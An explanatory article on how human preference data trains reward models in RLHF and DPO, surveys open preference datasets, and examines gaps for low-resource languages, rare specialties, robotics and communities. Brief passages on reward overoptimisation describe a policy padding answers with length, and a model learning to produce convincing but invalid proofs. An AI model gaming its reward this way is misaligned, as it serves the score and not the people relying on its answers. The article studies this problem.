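# Human-annotated preference data and the alignment of language models in domains that have none

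## How a reward model learns from human preferences

A language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text. Predicting text is a different task from answering questions helpfully and safely, so developers train the model further, a step they call alignment. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score answers roughly as people would judge them. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

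RLHF needs a dataset of human preferences, and nobody has made one for many languages, professions and kinds of problem. Looking at how RLHF uses this data where it exists helps show what those domains lack.

### The four parts of a preference pair

The basic record is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt (the request given to the model), two responses, and a label for the response that somebody judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that a recent source is worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

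Someone has to supply four things to create such a record: a prompt, two responses, a judgement between them, and a standard for what "better" means. The file includes the first three but usually omits the standard. The South African record does not show whether the person rewarded the correct name, the longer answer or the advice to check, and a reward model could learn any of these. In Anthropic's own data, as described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), each sample holds a prompt, two model-written responses and a worker's label for the more helpful or the more harmless one, "depending on the task at hand". The standard is in the task instructions, which are not part of the sample.

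The responses, the judgement and the standard also differ in how hard they are to get. A model can write two responses on almost any subject in seconds. The judgement requires a person who can read both and tell which is better, and the standard requires someone in a position to decide what counts as better.

### From demonstrations to a trained model

RLHF was first used on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. In 2022, OpenAI applied it to a broad range of requests to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Liu and colleagues still present the same sequence of steps as standard. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to do the human part of the work.

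In the first step, contractors wrote complete answers to about 13,000 training prompts to demonstrate good responses. They also wrote most of the prompts, because early users rarely sent the model instructions. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which are the most expensive form of human input per example. Liu and colleagues also point out that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

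At the second step, people only compare responses. For each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, a labeller ranked between four and nine model-written responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. There are therefore about ten times as many pairs as prompts, but the pairs are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together as if they were, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from one prompt as a unit.

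The third step, training the reward model, requires no further input from people. OpenAI took a language model with 6 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the higher number to the response the labeller ranked higher.

At the last step people contribute prompts and nothing else. The policy (the language model in training) answered about 31,000 unlabelled customer prompts, over 256,000 rounds in all. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximised was

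reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π_ref the supervised model from the first step. The subtracted term grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. It is there because the reward model is reliable only on responses fairly close to those it learned from. This last step is also where a modest amount of human judgement gets stretched the furthest, since the reward model grades answers that no person has read.

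Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 people who produced that data, although both groups came from the same hiring companies.

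### Turning choices into scores

No labeller's score goes into the reward model's training, only choices. The usual link between a choice and a score is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair this means making the following loss small:

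loss = −log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person preferred A, and 1.31 if the person preferred B.

| Score gap, A minus B | Probability that A wins | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
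| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The strength of each correction equals the probability the reward model gave to the response the person rejected. The model therefore changes a lot after a pair it got confidently wrong, and hardly at all after one it already orders correctly with a score gap of 3.0.

The gap between two scores estimates how consistently people would prefer one response to the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better that response is. If 73 out of 100 people would choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0, whatever their reasons. A small flaw that everybody notices therefore produces a larger gap than a serious flaw that people disagree about. Reward models are seldom trained on 100 opinions about one pair (most InstructGPT comparisons had a single labeller), so the estimate of how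 divided people are has to come from similar pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability that the first response is preferred as scores of 2 and 1, so preference data cannot distinguish between them. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting all the scores so that their labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The reward model also cannot learn from these comparisons that both responses to a prompt are bad. If two answers to a medical question are both wrong, the labeller still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

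The formula also assumes that all annotators share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the gap between two responses' scores by a number specific to each annotator. When that number is near zero, the annotator's choices are almost random; the larger it is, the more closely the choices follow the scores. But using one number per annotator assumes that each is equally reliable on every subject, when they may judge one type of prompt well and another badly.

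### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, part of its attraction is that a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can badly affect the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the same objective as the reinforcement learning step, reward minus a penalty for drift, and used the known form of its best solution to write the reward in terms of the policy:

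r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and is very expensive to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, however, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, with y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one:

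loss = −log sigmoid( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The policy now acts as its own reward model, scoring a response by how much more likely the policy makes it than the reference model did. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, covering sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, DPO did as well as PPO or better. But it still needs the same human-judged pairs and keeps the Bradley-Terry assumptions. Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would rather reuse a public preference dataset than collect a new one, but this isn't possible in a domain that has no public dataset. DPO depends on the dataset even more in one respect, because standard DPO learns only from the responses already in the pairs, while an explicit reward model can also score new answers to unlabelled prompts, as InstructGPT's did.

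### Who judged, and by what standard

Anthropic published the other well-known early dataset, HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a month after the InstructGPT paper. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold conversations with a model that offered two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response counts as the better one in training.

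The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In the second, an early reward model picked the best of several samples (usually 16) before the worker saw any, and this round added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The third round used models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week for about five weeks, and it added 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness. The three rounds produced about 162,000 comparisons in total, and roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data.

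| Part | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Customers (26,584) and labellers (6,623) | The crowdworker, during a live conversation |
| Responses | Four to nine, mostly from the supervised models | Two per turn, mostly from models with 52 billion parameters |
| Judgement | A ranking, usually by one contractor | One choice per turn by the crowdworker |
| Standard | Researchers' written instructions, plus answers in a chat room | Largely the worker's own sense of "helpful" and "harmful" |

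The two projects differ most in the last row. OpenAI's researchers wrote the standard down and then changed it. Contractors prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same two responses to a dangerous request could earn opposite labels. Smaller instructions seem to have affected the model too. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

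Bai and colleagues mostly let workers judge for themselves and did not remove anyone for disagreeing. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, but that figure measures agreement among labellers, not between labellers and researchers. The resulting reward model still chose correctly 86% of the time on a separate set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against an average of 75% for people in another laboratory's report. Random disagreement between workers partly averages out over many thousands of labels.

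An error that most workers share does not average out. Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. A reward model cannot distinguish this habit from a real preference. In its few confident mistakes on the test set, the reward model similarly scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

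Bai and colleagues also checked whether the scores fit the Bradley-Terry formula, under which a response that scores 1.0 higher than another should win about 73% of the time. On responses like those in the training set, the predicted and actual rates matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, and the predictions were slightly too cautious for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. But the reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the harmless response, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the helpful response.

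### Borrowing votes from the web

Researchers at Anthropic had addressed the shortage of labels in a paper a few months before the one on HH-RLHF. Good human feedback was expensive and the datasets were small, so Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for judgements that people had already made for other reasons. They built three sets of pairs:

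- 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, where the better answer was the one with clearly more upvotes (acceptance by the person who asked also counted in its favour)
- 1.1 million from Reddit, where two comment threads differed only in the final comment and the one with more upvotes won
- 1.4 million from Wikipedia, where an editor had undone suspected vandalism and the restored text beat the vandalised text

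The reward model trained first on preferences inferred from strangers' votes and undone edits, then on a small dataset for the actual task. Askell and colleagues called this extra first stage preference model pre-training, and Anthropic used it again for HH-RLHF. The stage required no new annotation, but people's reasons for voting or undoing an edit are only loosely related to what makes a good assistant.

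Pre-training on votes from other sources helped most when there were few labels from the final task. The final tasks included summaries, common-sense completions and ethical judgements. With 500 labelled pairs, pre-training clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller.

Reward models did better when they were pre-trained to match the better answer with the tag "good" and the worse one with the tag "bad" than when they were pre-trained to rank the two. The tags carry less information than the rankings, yet their average advantage was about 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 at 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking from one domain when it moves to another. To test this, they put 676 made-up symbols in an arbitrary order, pre-trained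 reward models on scrambled versions of that order, and then taught them the original. The more scrambled the version, the more slowly the models learned the original order, and past a certain point they did worse than models with no pre-training.

Using preferences from another domain carries the same risk, because those rankings may be wrong for the new domain, and checking this requires some labels from the new domain. Askell and colleagues thought the best source would be one very similar to the final task, but added that there typically isn't one.

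## What existing datasets cover and what a new domain lacks

Developers can train a reward model for a general English-speaking assistant without collecting any preferences, because several large preference datasets are free to download. Since HH-RLHF, these datasets have changed a good deal in who writes and judges the responses, but much less in language and subject.

### Six open datasets

Existing datasets show the main ways of producing preference pairs. SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) derives them from Reddit votes, much as Anthropic did for pre-training. In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and rated the replies. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates answers from other models. PRISM draws on diverse populations, and *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) notes that it records each annotator's cultural background.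 HelpSteer3-Preference, the newest of these datasets, relies on paid specialists. The datasets' sizes are hard to compare because some projects count pairs and others count messages or conversations.

| Dataset | Size | Source of prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who judged | Languages | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | About 162,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers | English | Everyday help, attempts to provoke harm |
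| SHP | About 385,000 pairs | Reddit posts | Reddit users | Reddit voters | English | Advice in 18 areas, such as cooking and law |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Many; about 41% of prompts in English | General |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, four responses each | Six existing datasets | A pool of different models | GPT-4 | English | General, with some coding and trick questions |
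| PRISM | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 participants in 75 countries | 21 models | The same participants | Mainly English | Open conversation, values, controversies |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | Public chat logs | 17 models | Three to five paid annotators per pair | English and 13 others | General, science, code |

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as the judge instead of human annotators, so its labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgement. The paper that introduced the dataset, *UltraFeedback* (2023), lists this among its limitations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, point out that GPT-4 is only 86.0% accurate on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, and tends to favour its own answers. They went back to human judges and tried to find better ones.

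Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA took their prompts from two public collections of ChatGPT conversations. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that users volunteered before April 2023, and WildChat has a million from the period up to April 2024. Two models answered each prompt, and contractors compared the answers. Contractors needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries took part. They rated each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses invalid.

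The researchers then discarded every sample that any annotator had declared invalid. For each remaining sample, they kept the three closest judgements and dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from the filtering, so the figure does not show how often specialists agree without it.

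General questions make up 46% of HelpSteer3-Preference, code 22%, languages other than English 20% and science 12%. Chinese accounts for 30% of the multilingual part and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170 pairs. The code part spans 14 programming languages, but all its prompts are in English. The dataset therefore doesn't cover Python questions asked in Korean, even though it contains both Korean and Python, or chemistry questions asked in Indonesian. The researchers also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so the dataset offers little guidance on dangerous requests in any language.

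### English, and everything else

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a language model to label the prompts in five popular open datasets, including UltraFeedback and the first version of HelpSteer. Four were 96–99% English. The fifth, the preference data for Tülu 3 (a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI), was about 12% non-English. Requests for information made up about half of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6% of the general-purpose datasets.

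Public chat logs, the source of many of these prompts, are more varied but far from representative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection associated with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations, but the International Telecommunication Union estimates that it accounts for only about 26% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, which together account for about 14% of internet users, appeared once each.

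A later release of 140,000 Arena votes includes 126 languages and is only 52% English, according to *mR3* (2025). But Polish, Russian and Chinese make up another 22%, which leaves about a quarter of the votes for the other 122 languages. The number of languages in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much data any one of them has. Even French is short of open data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for collecting votes on model answers, reports that large preference datasets are rare outside English.

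Professional fields are scarce too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, catalogued 129 public collections of prompts, most of them in English, and gave each a main subject:

| Main subject | Datasets out of 129 |
| --- | --- |
| General | 82 |
| Medicine | 7 |
| Coding | 5 |
| Business | 3 |
| Finance | 1 |
| Creative writing | 1 |
| Other | 30 |

Only 16 of the 129 datasets had ratings, preferences or other signals that a developer could use for RLHF. These figures count datasets, so a collection of 2,000 medical prompts counts as much as a general one with millions. A general dataset can also contain medical questions. Still, the catalogue shows that few people have built a public dataset for a particular profession, and domain scientists published only 19 of the 129.

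All of this concerns public data. Companies that run large chatbots probably have many more preference pairs in other languages, but they do not usually disclose them. Hospitals, universities and small-language communities do not benefit from the undisclosed data.

### Old prompts with new answers

These public datasets are also less varied than their size suggests, because new ones often reuse prompts from old ones. For example, all of UltraFeedback's prompts come from existing collections. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) lists their sources: about 21,000 from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks; 20,000 from ShareGPT; 10,000 each from two sets of instructions written largely by models; and about 3,000 in total from two sets of questions designed to trick models.

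*Tulu 3* (2024) then used 41,635 UltraFeedback prompts in its preference data, which has 354,192 pairs. About 116,000 other pairs use prompts from an earlier stage of the same model's training, and about 111,000 use prompts from WildChat. The answers and labels are new. Several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one.

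*ActiveUltraFeedback* (March 2026) described a new method for choosing which responses to compare. Its tests used prompts from UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 (which already included UltraFeedback's) and Skywork's 80,000-pair collection. The Skywork collection draws partly on HelpSteer2, whose prompts come from ShareGPT. Some questions that people typed into ChatGPT before April 2023 therefore entered these tests through two or three of the sources.

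Existing prompts are worth reusing, because a question about how to fix a bicycle stays useful after better models have made its old answers outdated. Tülu 3 kept the prompts of three existing datasets but generated new answers and labels, and models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. But new answers cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. When Tülu 3 expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more of the answers to the same prompts, average performance hardly changed, whereas adding pairs with new prompts improved it.

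The choice of prompts also affects what a model learns. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained models on different parts of UltraFeedback. The average score varied by less than one point between answers from strong, middling and weak models, but ranged from 56.7 to 58.9 across prompt sources. Part of that range must come from size, since the lowest-scoring source had 811 prompts and the highest-scoring had about 21,000. Size does not explain everything, because training on nearly 20,000 ShareGPT prompts lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 87.5, while no other source lowered it by more than about two points.

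Reuse can also spoil tests by putting test questions into the training data. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the first release of the Skywork collection accidentally contained such questions, and that other widely used datasets have the same problem. The reward models scored higher after the team removed the affected pairs, so the overlap had not raised their scores, but developers could not have known that in advance.

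Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, followed this kind of borrowing across all types of post-training data, not only preference pairs. They started from 83 popular datasets and used language models to read the documentation and trace each dataset's sources, which produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links. One dataset duplicated 46% of its own records because it had absorbed the same source more than once. Another had inherited 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test, though the dataset's makers never deliberately included them.

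Li and colleagues also found only 44 science datasets, and 16% of the links into them came from other science datasets, with the rest from mathematics, code and general data. The supply of new general data seems to be shrinking too. The network contains 41 general datasets from 2024 with no traceable ancestor, and 5 from 2025. Part of that drop may be an artefact of the method, which finds sources through the popular datasets that use them, because sources from 2025 have had less time to be used.

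The benchmarks have the same limits. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well reward models handle varied preferences. It took its candidate prompts from existing benchmarks and discarded any that were not in English, so a reward model could do well on it and still fail in Hindi.

### Five things that can be missing

A domain without curated data is a language, field or kind of task for which no checked preference dataset exists. The phrase covers very different situations. A domain can lack any of the four parts of a preference pair. It also helps to separate two reasons for lacking judgements: the right people may exist but be out of reach, or nobody may be able to judge at all. That gives five possible gaps:

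- **Realistic prompts:** requests like those that people in the domain would really make.
- **Responses that differ in the relevant way:** some good, some bad, and bad in the ways that matter there.
- **Available judges:** competent people whom the developer can find, pay and persuade to take part.
- **Anyone able to judge:** at least some people who can tell the better response from the worse one in a reasonable time.
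- **An agreed standard:** a shared idea of what "better" means.

Models can write prompts, but invented prompts are not always a good substitute for real ones. The Tülu 3 team had a model write requests from the point of view of many imagined people. Preference pairs built on the instruction-following requests helped, but those built on the mathematics and coding requests did not improve their target scores and slightly lowered the average.

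Models can also supply responses, but the pairs are of little use if every model makes the same mistake, or if the task is so easy for current models that their answers are equally good.

A dataset's standard may not suit everyone who uses it. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked the specialists judging code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. They then trained a reward model on only the code part and tested it on JudgeBench, whose coding pairs contain one correct and one incorrect solution. It chose correctly 54.8% of the time, little better than guessing, while a reward model trained only on the science part scored 66.7% on the same problems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the code model did worse because the annotators had considered style, while the test counts only correctness. If they are right, the specialists followed their instructions,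 but the data was still a poor fit for a user who only wants code that works.

Annotators' standards can also differ unintentionally. In a test that set a short correct answer against an incorrect one, the reward model trained on the English parts was right 84.6% of the time when the incorrect answer was also short, but only 59.8% when it was long. The accuracy of the model trained on the multilingual part fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the English and multilingual data, and the prompts came partly from different sources, so the cause is uncertain. Adding data from another domain does not always help, even when the same team collected all of it. On each of Wang and colleagues' two main tests, a model trained on all the data had a lower overall score than the better of the two specialised models.

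### Five domains compared

The five gaps are easier to tell apart in specific cases. The entries below are rough judgements about a typical project, and "partly" covers a wide range of cases.

| Domain | Realistic prompts | Usefully different responses | Available judges | Anyone able to judge | Agreed standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety answers in Bodo | Missing | Missing | Few | Yes | Partly |
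| A rare medical specialty | Mostly private | Partly | Very few | Yes | Partly |
| Robot failures | Yes | Missing | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| A proof no expert can check quickly | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows which are good | Very few | Not quickly | Yes |
| A community with unwritten norms | Partly | Partly | Some | Yes | Missing |

**Safety answers in Bodo.** Bodo is a language of north-eastern India with more than a million speakers. If Hindi turns up only once in 600 conversations, a public chat log is unlikely to contain many dangerous requests in Bodo. Translating English requests produces prompts, but they miss local slang, local scams and the habit of mixing languages in one sentence. If a model also writes poor Bodo, two of its answers may differ more in clarity than in safety, and the label will mostly record which one was readable. Dropping every sample with no valid response,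 as HelpSteer3-Preference does, would delete many of the pairs.

There is little direct evidence on safety data in Bodo, but an audit of three other languages suggests that it is scarce. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 resources that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. Claims that a dataset covered many languages often did not hold for individual languages. Lower-resource languages were especially short of test data that native speakers had reviewed and that was not machine-translated. Hausa, the language the audit classed as low-resource, has tens of millions of speakers, so Bodo, which has far fewer, is unlikely to have better data.

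A project with enough money could supply most of what Bodo lacks. *IndoPref* (2025) describes such a project for Indonesian. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch, models produced five responses to each, and two separate groups of native speakers rated the responses for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. A Bodo project would have to recruit from a much smaller population, and its annotators would need some training in what makes an answer dangerous. Much of that standard carries over from other languages, because instructions for making a poison are harmful in any language. Bodo speakers would have to decide what counts as an insult or an incitement locally.

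In a rare medical specialty, real questions exist in clinics and patient records, but privacy rules keep most of them there. A model can write plausible answers, but some will be wrong, and only a handful of specialists may notice the errors that matter, such as an unsuitable dose for one subtype of a disease. A general medical degree would satisfy a requirement like the one for HelpSteer3-Preference's science questions, but it is not enough to judge these answers.

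Higher pay can buy some of those specialists' time, but it cannot produce more specialists within the life of a project, and their patients need the same hours. The standard may also be incomplete, since doctors have few trials on which to base guidelines for a rare condition. If two specialists disagree about a treatment, asking three more doctors from outside the field would produce a majority without settling the question. Dropping the disputed cases would make the dataset look more consistent, but it would remove the cases where the model most needs guidance.

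In preference data for robots, the prompt is an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and the responses are attempts to carry it out, usually on video. Instructions are easy to write, and most people can see whether the cup ended up on the shelf. Failed attempts are scarce, because people who record robots to teach them mostly record the task going well. A reward model trained on those recordings gets very little information about how a task goes wrong.

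Money fills this gap most directly, because a laboratory can pay to run the robot until it fails or to have an operator fail on purpose. But deliberate failures may not look like accidental ones, and nobody can responsibly stage the accidents that matter most, such as a robot arm striking a person. Simulation can produce these accidents safely, but only as accurately as it reproduces the physics. Some failures are also invisible on video. A loose grip that happens to hold looks much like a secure one, and telling them apart requires force measurements or an engineer.

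Mathematics has many unsolved problems and an unusually clear standard, since a proof is either valid or it isn't. A model can produce many attempted proofs of any of these problems, but a specialist might need months to check a long proof in a narrow field. That yields one label, and a reward model needs thousands. A quicker opinion would reflect whether the proof looks convincing, and a model trained on such opinions would learn to write proofs that look convincing, whether or not they are valid.

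Paying people to translate proofs into a formal language that a computer can check step by step would be more useful than paying experts more to judge them, because higher pay does not reduce how much the experts have to check. The computer's check then replaces the expert's judgement as a verifiable reward. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but that's usually a much smaller job than checking the proof. This won't help with questions about history or strategy, where experts also struggle to judge long arguments and no program can check them.

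A religious or regional community might want a model to give advice on family disputes. Its members know which questions come up and can usually tell a respectful answer from an offensive one, so the community has people able to judge. But they may judge by different rules, and those rules may never have been written down. Outsiders cannot simply stand in for them. About 85% of the annotators for the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference were in the United States, Britain or Canada, so high agreement among them is no evidence about norms elsewhere.

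PRISM partly addresses this problem by recording who gave each judgement, which lets a developer see where groups differ. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* reports that a pre-trained model's internal activations separated the responses PRISM's participants preferred from those they rejected. The separation was much weaker or gone in the ordinary fine-tuned version. This early evidence is a reason not to assume that a model aligned on general data is a good starting point for a particular community, though it doesn't show which norms the participants were applying.

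A developer can recruit community members by paying them for their time, but payment does not give the developer the authority to decide whose view counts when elders and teenagers disagree, or when the people who sign up differ from those who stay away. Averaging the annotators' choices would favour whichever group supplied more of them. The community itself would have to choose a standard, or agree to let the model acknowledge several, before anyone could say that one answer was better than another.

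## Why reward models fail outside their training data

A hospital or a small-language community with no preference data of its own can download a reward model that someone else trained. The model will score any text, even text unlike its training data, but the score alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. The prompts, the responses and the standard for judging responses can each differ between the training data and the new use.

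A change in prompts is the easiest kind of distribution shift to notice. For example, a reward model trained on everyday questions may have to score answers about drug interactions, where a confident tone is a much less reliable sign of quality.

The responses can change even when the prompts stay the same. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so the policy ends up writing answers unlike any that annotators compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the policy will keep adding text long after it has stopped helping. They had seen policies do this in other experiments based on InstructGPT.

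The standard for judging a response can change even when the text is ordinary. *RMGAP* includes several explanations of armed robbery, one short and very formal, another casual and wordy. The formal one suits somebody who wants a precise legal definition, and the casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model trained on lawyers' choices would probably rank the formal one above the casual one for the workshop, even if its training data contained plenty of text like both.

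### What comparisons leave undetermined

Coverage is how well the training comparisons represent the kinds of prompts and responses the reward model will score. Poor coverage is a problem because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so two responses get a meaningful relative score only if some comparison links them.

Take four answers to the question "How do I fix a dripping tap?" Two are short (S1 and S2) and two are long (L1 and L2). Annotators compare the short answers with each other and the long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. They prefer S1 to S2 73% of the time and L1 to L2 73% of the time, which means a gap of 1.0 in each group. All of these scorings fit the data equally well:

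| Scoring | S1 | S2 | L1 | L2 | Predicted chance that L2 beats S1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | −9 | −10 | Under 0.1% |

Comparing one pair across the two groups would help to choose between the scorings, while another 100,000 comparisons within the groups would not. If people split evenly between S1 and L2, the two must have equal scores, so the scores become 0 for S2, 1 for S1 and L2, and 2 for L1. The formula then predicts that L1 beats S2 88% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

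A real reward model computes scores from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for each response, so it also ranks responses that annotators never compared. Suppose the short answers S1 and S2 have 30 and 20 words, the long answers L1 and L2 have 200 and 190, and the reward model uses only length. A score of 0.1 points per word reproduces the 1.0-point gap within each pair, but it also puts L2 16 points above S1. The reward model therefore predicts with near certainty that people prefer the long answers. This prediction may be correct, but it comes from the choice of feature and not from anyone's judgement.

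Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this into a quantity they call connectivity. It depends on the most troublesome pair of scoring functions, f and g, that the reward model could have learned, meaning two that nearly agree on the training comparisons but disagree on the test responses:

connectivity = smallest value, over all f and g, of: average of (gap under f − gap under g)² on the training pairs ÷ variance of (f − g) on the test responses

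If every answer about the tap can have its own score, scorings A and B agree on all the training pairs, so the numerator is zero and so is the connectivity. For the reward model that looks only at length, the connectivity is 100/7,250, or about 0.014, which is above zero because the comparisons fix the one number this model has to learn. A simple model can therefore avoid the ambiguity by ruling out the alternatives, but it will be confidently wrong if people don't judge by length.

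Accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the size of the true gap between two responses' scores, because a small error is less likely to reverse a large gap. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two in a guarantee. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. For typical models C falls with the square root of that number, so a reward model with a tenth of the connectivity needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model is able to represent the true scores.

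In simulations with 16 artificial items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when connectivity was high. Connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good. A developer who pairs every good answer with an obviously bad one may therefore learn little about the answers in between.

### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity in real data. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. One of the datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. All four reward models used the same frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and training changed only a final layer that turns its internal representation into a score. All the test pairs came from UltraFeedback.

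| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

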